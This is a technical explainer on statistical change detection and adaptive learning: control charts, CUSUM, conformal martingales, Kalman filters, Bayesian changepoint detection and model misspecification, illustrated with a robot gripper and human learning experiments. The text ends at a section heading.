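Suppose a robot measures its grip force but records only whether each reading is above or below the old average. If the average force rises by one standard deviation, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.5 for the full readings but 0.256 for the above-or-below records, so detection from the records takes about twice as long. If the readings instead become more scattered around the same average, they still fall above and below it as often as before, so the robot can't detect the change from the records.

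The bets can also miss a change that still shows in the score. In another of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's examples, readings spread evenly over a range begin to cluster around its middle. A bettor who expects high readings gains nothing from this, and the detection delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the mean time to false alarm, rather than as its logarithm.

A detector is sometimes more useful if it ignores a change. If a warehouse starts to send more heavy parts, the gripper will fail more often even if its pads are sound, but a model that predicts success from a part's weight would still be right. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) designed a weighted conformal martingale that ignores such shifts when monitoring deployed AI systems. It gives more weight to earlier observations whose inputs have since become more common. The p-values then stay uniform as long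 as these weights are accurate and the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same.

A second martingale monitors only the inputs. An alarm from the main detector alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as it does when pads wear out. Alarms from both detectors suggest that the inputs have moved too far from earlier data for the weights to correct for the shift.

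Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical spending records after a harmless shift in who was in the sample. An ordinary conformal martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. When the relation itself changed, the weighted martingale took an average of between 116 and 190 observations to detect it on three datasets. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, a method that tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value took between 537 and 803. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so ignoring harmless shifts added almost no delay.

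The theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee was wrong in early versions of the paper. Prinster and colleagues have since added the condition that the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Oily parts that arrive in batches would violate this condition, because the next grasp would depend more on the latest grasps than on older ones.

### How misjudged noise multiplies false alarms

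Many detectors in use still assume a particular distribution for the noise. The table shows what happens to Shewhart's chart, with limits at three standard deviations, when that assumption is wrong:

| True noise | Average number of readings per false signal |
|---|---|
| Normal, as assumed | 370 |
| Normal, with a standard deviation 20% larger than assumed | 81 |
| Student-t with three degrees of freedom, with the standard deviation as assumed | 72 |
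| Normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings, and limits based on the differences between neighbours | 30 |

If the standard deviation is 20% larger, the limits are really at 2.5 standard deviations. The Student-t distribution in the third row has heavy tails, so extreme readings are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance. To restore the rate of one false signal in 370 readings, the limits would have to be at 5.3 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of three standard deviations would then take about 70 readings on average instead of 2.

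In the last row, each reading resembles the one before, so an engineer who uses the common method of estimating noise from the differences between consecutive readings gets only 71% of the true standard deviation.

CUSUM also gives more false alarms if the noise is underestimated. Suppose it is set to detect a rise of one standard deviation in normally distributed readings, with a threshold of 6.9. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than assumed, the mean time to a false alarm drops from about 6,400 readings to about 900. In general, the same error lowers the guaranteed mean time for a threshold *b* from e^*b* to e^(*b*/1.44) (1.44 is 1.2 squared). The proportional loss is greatest at high thresholds, which are used when false alarms must be rare, so a threshold meant to guarantee a mean time of a million readings guarantees only about 15,000.

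Correlation affects sums more than single readings. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, readings two apart 0.25 and so on, the variance of a long sum is about three times what it would be for independent readings. The threshold then has to be about three times as high to keep false alarms as rare, which triples the delay. A better detector can't avoid this, because each correlated reading provides only a third as much evidence of a lasting shift in the mean.

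The gripper has the same problem if oily parts come in batches. Suppose it still fails on 10% of grasps, but each failure raises the chance that the next grasp fails to 40%. The rule of three failures in a row then gives a false alarm about every 100 grasps instead of every 1,110. The generalized CUSUM in Xie and colleagues' survey corrects this by using the probability of each outcome given the earlier ones. If worn pads fail half the time regardless of the previous grasp, a second failure in a row has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 instead of 5.

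### Baselines estimated from too few data

Even if the noise has the assumed form, the robot must usually estimate its size from a limited record. When an engineer estimates a standard deviation from 25 normal readings, the true value is at least 20% larger than the estimate about one time in seven.

A success rate near 0.9 has a standard error of 0.021 if the estimate comes from 200 grasps, and 0.042 if it comes from 50. Errors of this size matter to the CUSUM built for a fall from 0.9 to 0.5:

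| True success rate with sound pads | Approximate mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7,300 grasps |
| 0.88 | 2,700 grasps |
| 0.86 | 1,200 grasps |

If the true rate is above 0.9 instead, false alarms become rarer than intended.

Monitoring for longer after the change doesn't make up for a short baseline, as with the gripper that wore out after five grasps. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a general version of this for detectors that must limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm while assuming nothing about the distributions before and after the change. For any fixed number of observations before the change, there are changes that such a detector will probably miss.

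### What the remedies cost

Clipping extreme readings is a simple protection against heavy tails. In the CUSUM for a rise of one standard deviation, a reading *x* adds *x* − 0.5, so a single reading of 7.4 raises an alarm. This almost never happens with normal noise, but it happens about once in 2,000 readings with the heavy-tailed noise in the table. If the robot replaces every reading above 3 with 3, no reading can add more than 2.5, so it takes at least three readings to raise an alarm.

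For normal readings, clipping at 3 only slightly lowers the average gain after the change, from 0.50 to 0.49 per reading. With clipping, a very large change takes three readings to detect instead of one. Clipping is a bigger problem when the change consists only of more frequent extremes, such as when a motor starts to jam occasionally, because it removes most of the evidence for the change. For noise with heavy tails, or data in which an adversary has corrupted a small share of the readings, Shin and colleagues point to robust bets that they can build into e-detectors.

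Requiring persistence means waiting until several successive readings are outside the limits before signaling a change. With the heavy-tailed noise and limits at three standard deviations, requiring two in a row raises the mean time to false alarm from 72 readings to about 5,300. The average wait to detect a shift of three standard deviations rises only from 2 readings to 6, but for a shift of one standard deviation it rises from 43 to about 1,900.

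Requiring a change to persist also filters out one-off anomalies, but it works poorly against correlated noise. If a reading outside the limits has a 40% chance of being followed by another, requiring two in a row makes false alarms only 2.5 times rarer, compared with 73 times if the readings were independent.

Engineers can deal with heavy tails, correlation and a wrong variance together by calibrating the detector on held-out episodes in which they know nothing changed. They run it on each complete episode, record the highest value the detector's statistic reaches, and set the threshold just above the largest of these values. If a new unchanged episode is exchangeable with the *n* held-out ones, it has at most a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of a false alarm, however the readings within an episode depend on one another.

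Calibrating the threshold on held-out episodes takes a lot of data. A 1% false-alarm rate per episode requires 99 held-out episodes, and a 0.1% rate requires 999. The rate is guaranteed only on average over possible sets of held-out episodes. With 99 episodes, there is a 5% chance that the threshold is low enough for more than 3% of future unchanged episodes to trigger an alarm. Designers who can't collect enough episodes sometimes fit an extreme-value distribution to the largest errors and extrapolate, as in a cart-pole agent discussed later. Calibration doesn't help if the held-out episodes all come from a clean laboratory and the robot works in a dusty warehouse.

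### Fixed and rolling baselines

A robot can also use a rolling baseline, comparing recent observations with those shortly before them. This lets it adapt to a new warehouse without anyone recalibrating it, but it can miss slow drift because the baseline shifts too.

Suppose the pads wear evenly, so that the robot's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over 40,000 grasps, or by 0.00001 per grasp. The robot compares its last 100 grasps with the 1,000 before them. The midpoints of these two periods are 550 grasps apart, so their success rates differ by only 0.0055 on average. Chance alone gives the success rate over 100 grasps a standard deviation of at least 0.03. The robot can miss the entire decline, because the difference is well within the noise and never grows, as the baseline falls as fast as the recent success rate.

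With a fixed baseline of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 after 10,000 grasps and 0.2 after 20,000, so an alarm will eventually go off. With a rolling baseline that ended 10,000 grasps ago, the gap would also exceed 0.1. Drift can be detected only if the baseline is old enough for the change since then to be noticeable.

An abrupt change is visible against a rolling baseline only for a limited time. If the rate suddenly drops to 0.8, then after 1,100 grasps the baseline and the recent period both lie entirely after the drop and no longer differ. A robot that has not raised an alarm by then will treat 0.8 as normal. The same shift happens more slowly in a conformal martingale that ranks each observation among all earlier ones, because the old observations stay in the record, though their share of it shrinks. Prinster and colleagues' detector prevents this by no longer adding observations to its comparison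 set once it starts to adapt to new inputs.

A fixed baseline also raises alarms for slow, harmless changes. The brightness of a robot's camera picture varies with daylight, so a rolling baseline suits it. The robot's success rate needs a fixed baseline, because a gripper that drops half its parts is a problem even if it wore out slowly.

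## How can a learner tell a noisy world from a changeable one?

Some learners revise an estimate after every observation instead of raising an alarm, and adapt to changes by adjusting how fast they learn. After each observation, the learner computes its prediction error, the difference between what it observed and what it expected, and moves its estimate by a fraction of that error. This fraction is the learning rate. The learner ignores the new observation if the rate is 0 and forgets all the earlier ones if it is 1. If the learning rate stays constant, the estimate is an exponentially weighted moving average, as in the EWMA chart.

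The best learning rate depends on why the observations vary. If they are noisy, each one gives little information about the underlying value, so the learner should update its estimate slowly. If the value itself keeps changing, old observations go out of date, so the learner should update quickly. But noise and change both make observations more variable, so the learner can't choose the right rate from the size of its prediction errors alone.

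### Two worlds with equally erratic readings

Suppose the grip of a robot's rubber pads rises and falls with temperature and dust. Between one grasp and the next, the true grip changes by a random amount with variance *v*, and the robot's sensor adds independent noise with variance *s* to each measurement. If both are normally distributed and the robot knows *v* and *s*, the Kalman filter gives the best estimate of the grip. Piray and Daw (2021) start from this filter in their theory of how people and animals learn, *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*. They call *v* volatility and *s* stochasticity.

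The filter stores an estimate *m* and a variance *w*, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. For each reading *o*, it computes a learning rate *α* and updates both numbers:

*α* = (*w* + *v*)/(*w* + *v* + *s*)

*m* ← *m* + *α*(*o* − *m*)

*w* ← (1 − *α*)(*w* + *v*)

The learning rate is the share of the uncertainty about the next reading that comes from the hidden value, with the rest coming from the sensor. It settles at a steady level after a few readings. At that level, *P* = *w* + *v* satisfies *P*² = *v*(*P* + *s*), which gives the last row of this table:

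| | Noisy world | Changeable world |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance, *v* | 1 | 8 |
| Noise variance, *s* | 4 | 0.5 |
| Variance of successive differences, *v* + 2*s* | 9 | 9 |
| Covariance of neighbouring differences, −*s* | −4 | −0.5 |
| Correlation of neighbouring differences | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| Steady learning rate | 0.39 | 0.94 |

The difference between two successive readings contains one step of drift and two sensor errors, so its variance is *v* + 2*s*. This is 9 in both worlds, so a robot that looked only at how much its readings change from one to the next could not tell the worlds apart.

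A learner can tell the two worlds apart by what follows a jump in the readings. In a noisy world, a jump up tends to be followed by a jump down, while in a changeable world the readings mostly stay near their new level. When noise pushes one reading up, it raises the difference from the previous reading and lowers the difference to the next, because the next reading doesn't share the error. Noise therefore gives neighbouring differences a covariance of −*s*. Drift adds nothing to this covariance because its steps are independent of one another.

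The robot needs a fairly long record to see this. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2 when estimated from 20 differences, so the robot could easily confuse the two worlds. With 100 differences, the standard error is about 0.1 or less, which is small enough to distinguish −0.44 from −0.06.

Using the wrong learning rate makes predictions less accurate. In the noisy world, a rate of 0.94 raises the variance of the prediction errors from 6.6 to 8.6. In the changeable world, a rate of 0.39 raises it from 9.0 to 13.4.

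The test also relies on the sensor's errors being independent. Suppose the true grip never changes, but dirt on the sensor gives neighbouring errors a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step between readings. Neighbouring differences then have a correlation of −0.25, so the robot would wrongly infer a drift variance twice as large as the noise variance and settle on a learning rate of 0.73. It could detect the mistake by comparing readings further apart, because drift would make their differences grow without limit, whereas differences due to lingering noise level off.

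### Learners that are blind to noise or to change

When *v* and *s* are unknown and may vary, no exact formula is practical. Piray and Daw's model tracks many candidate pairs of values, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the observations well. Noise and change are competing explanations for the same variability, so the model attributes less of it to change when it attributes more to noise.

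They then disabled one half of the model at a time, and the damaged learners adjusted in the wrong direction when the factor they could not represent changed. In the noisy world above, a learner that assumes *s* is always 0.5 will explain the difference variance of 9 by setting *v* to 8, and will use a rate of 0.94. If the sensor's noise variance then doubles from 4 to 8, the rate should fall from 0.39 to 0.30, but this learner infers still more drift and raises its rate to 0.97. A learner that cannot represent change makes the opposite error and lowers its rate when the world starts changing faster.

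Piray and Daw use the competition to explain two seemingly conflicting results from animal experiments. Hall and Pearce taught rats that a tone predicted a moderate shock, then made the shock stronger. Rats that heard a few tones without any shock just before the change learned about the stronger shock faster. But animals that were rewarded after only half of the signals are slower to learn that the rewards have stopped than animals that were rewarded every time. On Piray and Daw's account, a sudden break in a reliable pattern suggests that the world is changeable, while irregularity from the beginning suggests that it is noisy.

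### When the value jumps

The Kalman filter assumes a steady drift. When a value stays constant for a long time and then jumps, no constant learning rate works well. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share whose price varies around $10 with a variance of 1 until a court case moves the average to $20. At a learning rate of 0.2, a trader's estimate takes 11 days to come within a dollar of the new average. At a rate of 1, it takes one day, but while the average is stable, the variance of the trader's errors is 2 instead of 1.1.

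The learner needs to average over the observations since the last change. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) compute a probability for every possible number of these observations, called the run length. Fearnhead and Liu found the method independently in the same year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), which builds it into a bandit agent. Shiryaev's procedure tracks the probability of a single change to a known distribution, whereas Adams and MacKay's method allows any number of changes to unknown distributions.

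Suppose a gripper has succeeded in 18 of 20 grasps since its last change of pads, and the hazard rate is 1/100. The robot assumes that every success rate is equally likely after a change, so after *f* failures in *n* grasps it predicts a failure with probability (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 3/22, or 0.136, for the current run and 0.5 for a new run. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot starts with a 99% probability that the current run continues and a 1% probability that a change has occurred since the last grasp.

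The next grasp fails. Each run length's probability is multiplied by the probability it gave to the failure, which leaves 0.99 × 0.136 = 0.135 for the old run and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the new one. Dividing by their total, 0.14, gives 96.4% and 3.6%. Finally, the robot allows for a change before the next grasp by moving 1% of the probability from every run to a new run of length zero. Two more failures, with the same steps, give these probabilities:

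| | Before | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since the 20 grasps | 99% | 95.5% | 84.5% | 60.5% |
| Latest change just before the first failure | 1% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 30.9% |
| Latest change after the first failure | – | 1.0% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

The robot predicts the outcome of the next grasp by averaging the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so it never has to decide whether the pads have worn. After three failures, this gives a 45% chance of another failure, compared with 24% for a robot that assumed a constant success rate.

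With a constant hazard rate, the probability of run length zero always equals the hazard rate, here 1%, because no observation has yet tested that possibility. An alarm based on this probability would therefore never go off. Evidence for a change appears only in the probabilities of run lengths of one or more.

The list of run lengths grows with every observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable long runs once their total probability is below a limit such as 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average level jumps between layers of rock. The inferred run length fell to zero at the visible jumps, and the predictions became less certain just afterwards, as they should when few relevant data remain.

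The method has no category for an anomaly, so if the three failures came from one oily part, the robot will treat them as partial evidence of a change and then have to infer a second change when dry parts return.

### What a wrong hazard rate does

Adams and MacKay chose the hazard rate by hand for each set of data: 1/250 for the well, and 1/1000 per week for a record of coal-mining disasters. The choice makes a large difference. The same three failures after 18 successes in 20 grasps lead to very different conclusions:

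| Assumed hazard rate | Probability of no change | Predicted chance that the fourth grasp fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 45% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 69% |

If the assumed rate of change is too high, the robot keeps discarding good data. At 1/10 per grasp, it can never learn its success rate precisely, because it expects its chance of success to change about every ten grasps. However many successes it has in a row, it will still predict at least a 5% chance of failure.

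Assuming too low a rate of change delays the response to a real change, but often only slightly. A rate ten times too low adds as much delay as making false alarms ten times rarer, which is about 5 grasps after a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and about 50 after a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

The hazard rate also limits how much certainty a learner should carry from one observation to the next. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the best rule for tracking a source that switches between two states. Before each observation, the learner allows for a possible switch, so the odds it carries forward can't exceed 99 to 1 at a hazard rate of 1/100, or 9 to 1 at 1/10, however much evidence came before.

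A learner can estimate the hazard rate, or how often changes occur, instead of assuming it. *A delta-rule approximation to Bayesian inference in change-point problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) describes a hierarchical model for doing this. If the learner could see the changes, it could count them. Because it has to infer them, it must consider different numbers of past changes as well as different run lengths.

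The estimate of the hazard rate improves with the number of changes rather than the number of observations. Even if the learner identifies ten changes correctly, the standard error is still about a third of the hazard rate. If a gripper's pads last 10,000 grasps, one robot needs about 100,000 grasps to reach that accuracy. A warehouse with many grippers could reach it sooner by pooling their records.

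### People learn faster when the odds keep changing

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people adjust their learning in this way in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, one color was correct 80% of the time, and which color that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the changeable phase first.

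Participants gave new outcomes more weight when the odds were changing. Their average learning rate in each phase was within one standard error of a Bayesian learner's, which inferred the volatility from the outcomes alone. The Bayesian learner also predicted individual choices better than models with one or two learning rates fitted to each person. In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner, and the difference in learning rates was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

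Later results mostly agree. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* reports that people used higher rates in a volatile environment than in a stable one even when trials from the two were randomly mixed, which suggests they remember a suitable rate for each environment. But *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant effect of volatility when it estimated a rate for every trial and averaged the rates over each phase. It suggests that the unequal phase lengths in Behrens and colleagues' design may be partly responsible.

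The coloured-rectangle task can't show whether people distinguish change from noise. Piray and Daw point out that the variance of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its probability, so an experimenter can't make such outcomes noisier without changing that probability. Researchers have since given similar tasks to language models, with results described later.

Matthew Nassar and colleagues began experiments in 2010 in which, according to Piray and Daw, participants predicted the next number in a series whose average occasionally jumped. The numbers were noisier in some blocks than in others. Participants' learning rates rose after a jump and were lower in noisier blocks.

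*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the formula for a simplified Bayesian learner that reproduces much of this behaviour. It keeps a single estimate and sets its learning rate to

*α* = *Ω* + (1 − *Ω*)*τ*,

where *Ω* is the probability that the average has just jumped and *τ* is the relative uncertainty about the current average, which shrinks as a run gets longer. If a jump is certain, the rate is 1. If there was certainly no jump, it is *τ*.

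The learner calculates *Ω* from the hazard rate and the Bayes-factor surprise described earlier, treating every number from 0 to 300 as equally likely after a jump. With a hazard rate of 1/10, a *τ* of 0.1 and predictions that have a standard deviation of 10, an error of 30 gives a 46% probability of a jump and a learning rate of 0.51. If the standard deviation is 25, the same error gives only a 5% probability of a jump and a learning rate of 0.14.

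### Do people mistake noise for change?

In Nassar's task, the jumps were much larger than the noise. Pulcu and Browning (2025) argue in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* that this made jumps and noise easy to tell apart. They designed a harder test in which volatile blocks with little noise and stable blocks with more noise covered a similar range of values, so only the order of the outcomes distinguished them. Seventy people chose between two shapes that brought varying wins and losses, in six blocks of 60 trials.

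People's learning rates rose with volatility, as they should, but did not fall consistently with noise. In the stable blocks, people learned faster when there was more noise. An ideal Bayesian learner that saw the same outcomes adjusted correctly to both volatility and noise.

When this learner was made completely unable to detect noise, its learning sped up far too much in noisy blocks to match the human results. It matched them better when its estimates were made coarse, in the extreme case limited to "high" and "low" values for noise and for volatility. Pulcu and Browning conclude that people do respond to noise, but estimate it so roughly that they mistake some of it for change.

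Much larger experiments suggest the opposite. In a task that Piray and Daw introduced in 2024, participants move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements create volatility and the wind creates noise, and each is high or low in different blocks. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the task with 2,532 people. Learning rates rose when the bird moved more and fell when the wind was stronger, as in the 2024 study. A follow-up with 723 people found the same pattern with yes-or-no outcomes. In that version, a wave could carry a treasure away from where an animal had left it, which let the researchers adjust noise separately from the odds of a switch.

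Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Fang and Piray's participants knew that a bird and the wind both affected where the bags fell, although they had to work out how much each one did. Pulcu and Browning's participants had no such story to help them separate the causes. Someone who doesn't know that a value drifts gradually may expect sudden jumps and learn quickly after every large error, and noise makes large errors more common.

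Some people also get it wrong, which the average doesn't show. Fang and Piray classified 349 participants (14%) as blind to noise because they clearly learned faster in stronger wind, though they responded correctly to the bird. Another 315 were blind to change and learned more slowly when the bird moved more. Only 526 adjusted to both factors more strongly than the average person in the 2024 study, and the remaining 53% fitted none of these three strict definitions.

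Piray and Daw proposed that people with anxiety fail to recognize noise and so treat chance setbacks as signs of change. The evidence for this is mixed. The noise-blind group scored higher on anxiety and depression than the change-blind group, which scored higher on problems such as gambling. Across the whole sample, however, anxiety and depression had no significant relation to how people adjusted to noise, though they were associated with a higher learning rate overall.

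### Too much reaction in stable worlds, too little in unstable ones

A learner can adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this in *Detecting Regime Shifts* with two urns, one of mostly red balls and the other of mostly blue. A computer started by drawing from the red urn and could switch permanently to the blue one before any draw. In the first of three experiments, forty people knew the mix of colours and the probability of a switch. After each ball, they estimated whether the switch had happened.

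Suppose the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch from the red urn to the blue one is 2% before each draw. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has happened is only 3%. If instead each urn is 90% its own colour and the chance of a switch is 20%, that probability is 69%. Someone who answered 30% in both cases would overreact in the first, where the world is stable and noisy, and underreact in the second, where it is unstable and the signals are clear.

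Massey and Wu found this pattern in all three experiments. They attribute it to system neglect, which means that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. The theory predicts only how reactions compare across environments, so it would also fit people who overreacted in all of them, as long as they overreacted most in stable, noisy ones.

System neglect extends an earlier finding by Griffin and Tversky about unchanging situations. If a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, 32 heads in 60 tosses favour the 70% rate by about 30 to 1, while 4 heads in 5 favour it by only about 13 to 1. People find 4 heads in 5 more convincing, because the proportion of heads stands out more than the number of tosses.

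The same pattern has appeared in other tasks. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, people forecast the next value of a series. They overreacted to their errors in stable environments and underreacted in unstable ones, and overreacting hurt their forecasts more than underreacting did. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports that a system-neglect model fitted the probability estimates of 30 people well, and *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* extends the theory to how people set prices.

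System neglect is compatible with Behrens and colleagues' result, because people can learn faster in volatile conditions and still not learn fast enough. A robot that used one compromise learning rate in both worlds would show an extreme form of system neglect. At a rate of 0.65, it would respond too strongly to sensor noise in the noisy world, where the best rate is 0.39, and adjust too slowly to changes in the changeable world, where the best rate is 0.94.

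## Can an agent keep updating and never notice that its model is wrong?

An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly after every observation and still miss a change that its model leaves out. Suppose a robot assumes that its gripper has a constant success rate, which it estimates from its whole record. After 900 successes in 1,000 grasps, the estimate is 0.9. Then the pads wear, the true rate falls to 0.5, and half of the next 100 grasps fail. The robot now has 950 successes in 1,100 grasps, so it estimates the rate at 0.864.

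Each failure lowers the estimate by less than 0.001, which is correct if the rate is constant. The robot also remains confident:

| Grasps since the rate fell to 0.5 | Estimated success rate | Standard deviation of the estimate, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.864 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.010 |
| 7,000 | 0.550 | 0.006 |

Even after 7,000 grasps with worn pads, the estimate is nine of its own standard deviations too high.

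A simple check finds the problem much sooner. At a success rate of 0.9, the last 100 grasps should include about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 3. There were 50, about 13 standard deviations too many. The robot had this information, but its estimate depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not on their order.

The learners in the previous section would have coped, because their models allow for change. But they have the same weakness when they face anything that their models leave out.

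### The closest wrong hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a Bayesian learner when none of its hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, its beliefs end up confined to the fixed set of hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those from which the true distribution has the smallest KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a finite list of parameters.

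Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, sound pads with a success rate of 0.9 and worn pads with a rate of 0.5, but the true rate is 0.8. The divergence is 0.044 from the first hypothesis and 0.193 from the second, so each grasp adds an average of 0.148 units of evidence for sound pads. After 80 successes in 100 grasps, the odds of sound pads have risen by a factor of nearly 3 million. The robot is now practically certain that its pads are sound, although its grasps fail twice as often as it believes.

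If the true rate is about 0.73, the two hypotheses fit equally well. The balance of evidence then shifts at random, so the robot becomes almost sure of one, later almost sure of the other, and never settles. Berk also gives an example in which beliefs never converge.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou examine how departing from Bayes' rule can help a single agent in Berk's setting. The gripper robot, for example, could benefit if it stopped updating when it gave a 75% probability to its pads being sound. Its average prediction would then be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is exactly right. Bayes' rule would move that prediction towards 0.9.

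Comparing hypotheses within a model can't show that the whole model is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The total measures how well the model as a whole predicted the data, but the division removes that information from the results. If both of the robot's hypotheses had made the record a million times less probable, its beliefs would be the same, so its near-certainty about sound pads means only that the other hypothesis did worse at predicting the record.

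A longer list of hypotheses helps only if it includes the right pattern. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, describes someone who believes that coin tosses are independent but doesn't know how often the coin lands heads. If the coin always alternates between heads and tails, this person becomes ever more certain that it is an ordinary fair coin. Adding alternation to the list fixes this case, but the person would still miss any other pattern that isn't on the list. In theory a prior can cover every computable pattern, but Weinstein points out that nobody can compute such a prior.

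### Checking predictions against the record

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that criticizing a model is a separate task from estimating its parameters. In a predictive check, the agent chooses a statistic, works out the range it should fall in if the model is right, and sees whether the observed value is far outside that range. The check on the last 100 grasps was a predictive check.

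Box took the predictions from the prior, before the model had learned from the data. This can make the check very weak. If the robot starts out treating every success rate as equally likely, it also treats every number of failures from 0 to 100 in its first 100 grasps as equally likely, so no count can look surprising. Donald Rubin in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern in 1996, developed posterior predictive checks, which use the fitted model's predictions instead.

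Whether a check reveals that a model is wrong depends on the statistic used. The robot's 1,100 grasps include 150 failures, exactly the number that its fitted rate of 0.864 predicts, so checking the total reveals no problem. Likewise, 100 tosses of the alternating coin include 50 heads, the number expected from a fair coin. But the alternating coin changes sides 99 times, while a fair coin would change sides about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent therefore needs some idea of what might be wrong to choose a statistic that would reveal it. It could check hundreds of statistics, but it would then need stricter limits on each to avoid more false alarms.

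Critics also object that posterior predictive checks use the same data twice, to fit the model and then to test it. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 grasps with sound pads, then in 50 of 100 with worn ones. If it fits the model to only the first 100 grasps, the later failures exceed the predicted number by 9 standard deviations, even allowing for uncertainty about the rate. If it fits the model to all 200, they exceed it by only 3.5, because the later failures have already raised the predicted number. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger proposed checks in 2000 that reduce this bias. Because a robot's data arrive in order, it can avoid the bias more simply by testing each prediction on grasps it has not yet used to fit the model.

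With enough data, a check will also reject a model that is good enough to use. If the model predicts a success rate of 0.9 and the true rate is 0.895, the difference hardly matters to a warehouse. But after 100,000 grasps, the observed rate will typically be more than five standard deviations below the prediction. The robot therefore needs to check how large the error is as well as whether chance could explain it.

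The most fundamental objection to a model check is that it doesn't supply an alternative model. If evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another, as Sober holds, a poor result can't count against the model until someone proposes a rival. Even without a rival, a failed check can justify an inspection, a search for other explanations or more cautious behaviour, although it doesn't give the probability that the model is wrong.

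*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that hedges against the possibility that the true model is missing from its set. It becomes more cautious when its models explain past observations poorly, and less so when one explains them well. The agent doesn't need to know what is missing, but its behaviour may never settle, because these changes in caution can produce cycles. For example, a robot might respond to unexplained failures by gripping slowly, regain confidence because slow grasps go as predicted, and then return to the fast grasps that caused the trouble.

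### Noise as an excuse

A model that assumes enough noise can accommodate almost any observation. Suppose a sensor measures grip force with normally distributed noise of variance *s*², and worn pads shift the average reading by *d*. The KL divergence is then

*d*²/(2*s*²).

Doubling the assumed standard deviation cuts the average evidence from each reading after the change to a quarter. If the size of the change, *d*, and the assumed standard deviation, *s*, are both 1, each reading adds an average of 0.5 units of evidence, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 needs about 14 readings to detect the change. A robot that assumes a standard deviation of 2 gets an average of only 0.125 units from the same readings and needs about 55. If it assumes 10, it needs nearly 1,400.

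A robot that estimates noise from its own prediction errors can mistake a change in its environment for noise. It then overestimates the noise, which makes the next change harder to notice. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and the average reading is 0 for 100 readings and 4 for the next 100. Fitting a model with a constant average gives an average of 2 and a variance of 5, because the model treats the shift as extra noise. A further shift of 4 would then provide 1.6 units of evidence per reading instead of 8.

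If the robot assumes too much noise, its errors will be smaller than expected. When it assumes twice the true standard deviation, the variance of its errors is a quarter of the assumed variance, which is easy to see in 100 readings. But this check fails if the robot estimated the noise from data recorded both before and after the shift, because the assumed variance then matches the variance in that data. The robot would have to look at the order of the errors, nearly all of which are negative before the shift and positive after it.

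Specific excuses can also protect a model. Gershman (2018) argues in *How to never be wrong* that people can rationally keep a belief by blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary hypothesis. Suppose the gripper fails three times on one part, 1 part in 100 is oily, and oily parts always slip. If the prior probability of wear is 1/1000, the probability of wear is now only about 1%, compared with 11% if the robot's model left out oil, so it is reasonable to blame the part.

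Oil becomes a less plausible explanation with each part the gripper fails on. If the gripper also fails three times on a second part, the probability of worn pads rises to 13%, and after a third such part it is 64%. The chance of three oily parts in a row is one in a million. If the robot could raise its estimate of how common oily parts are after every failure, it would be much slower to suspect its pads, just as a robot with adjustable noise is slow to notice a shift.

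### Dropping a model after unlikely news

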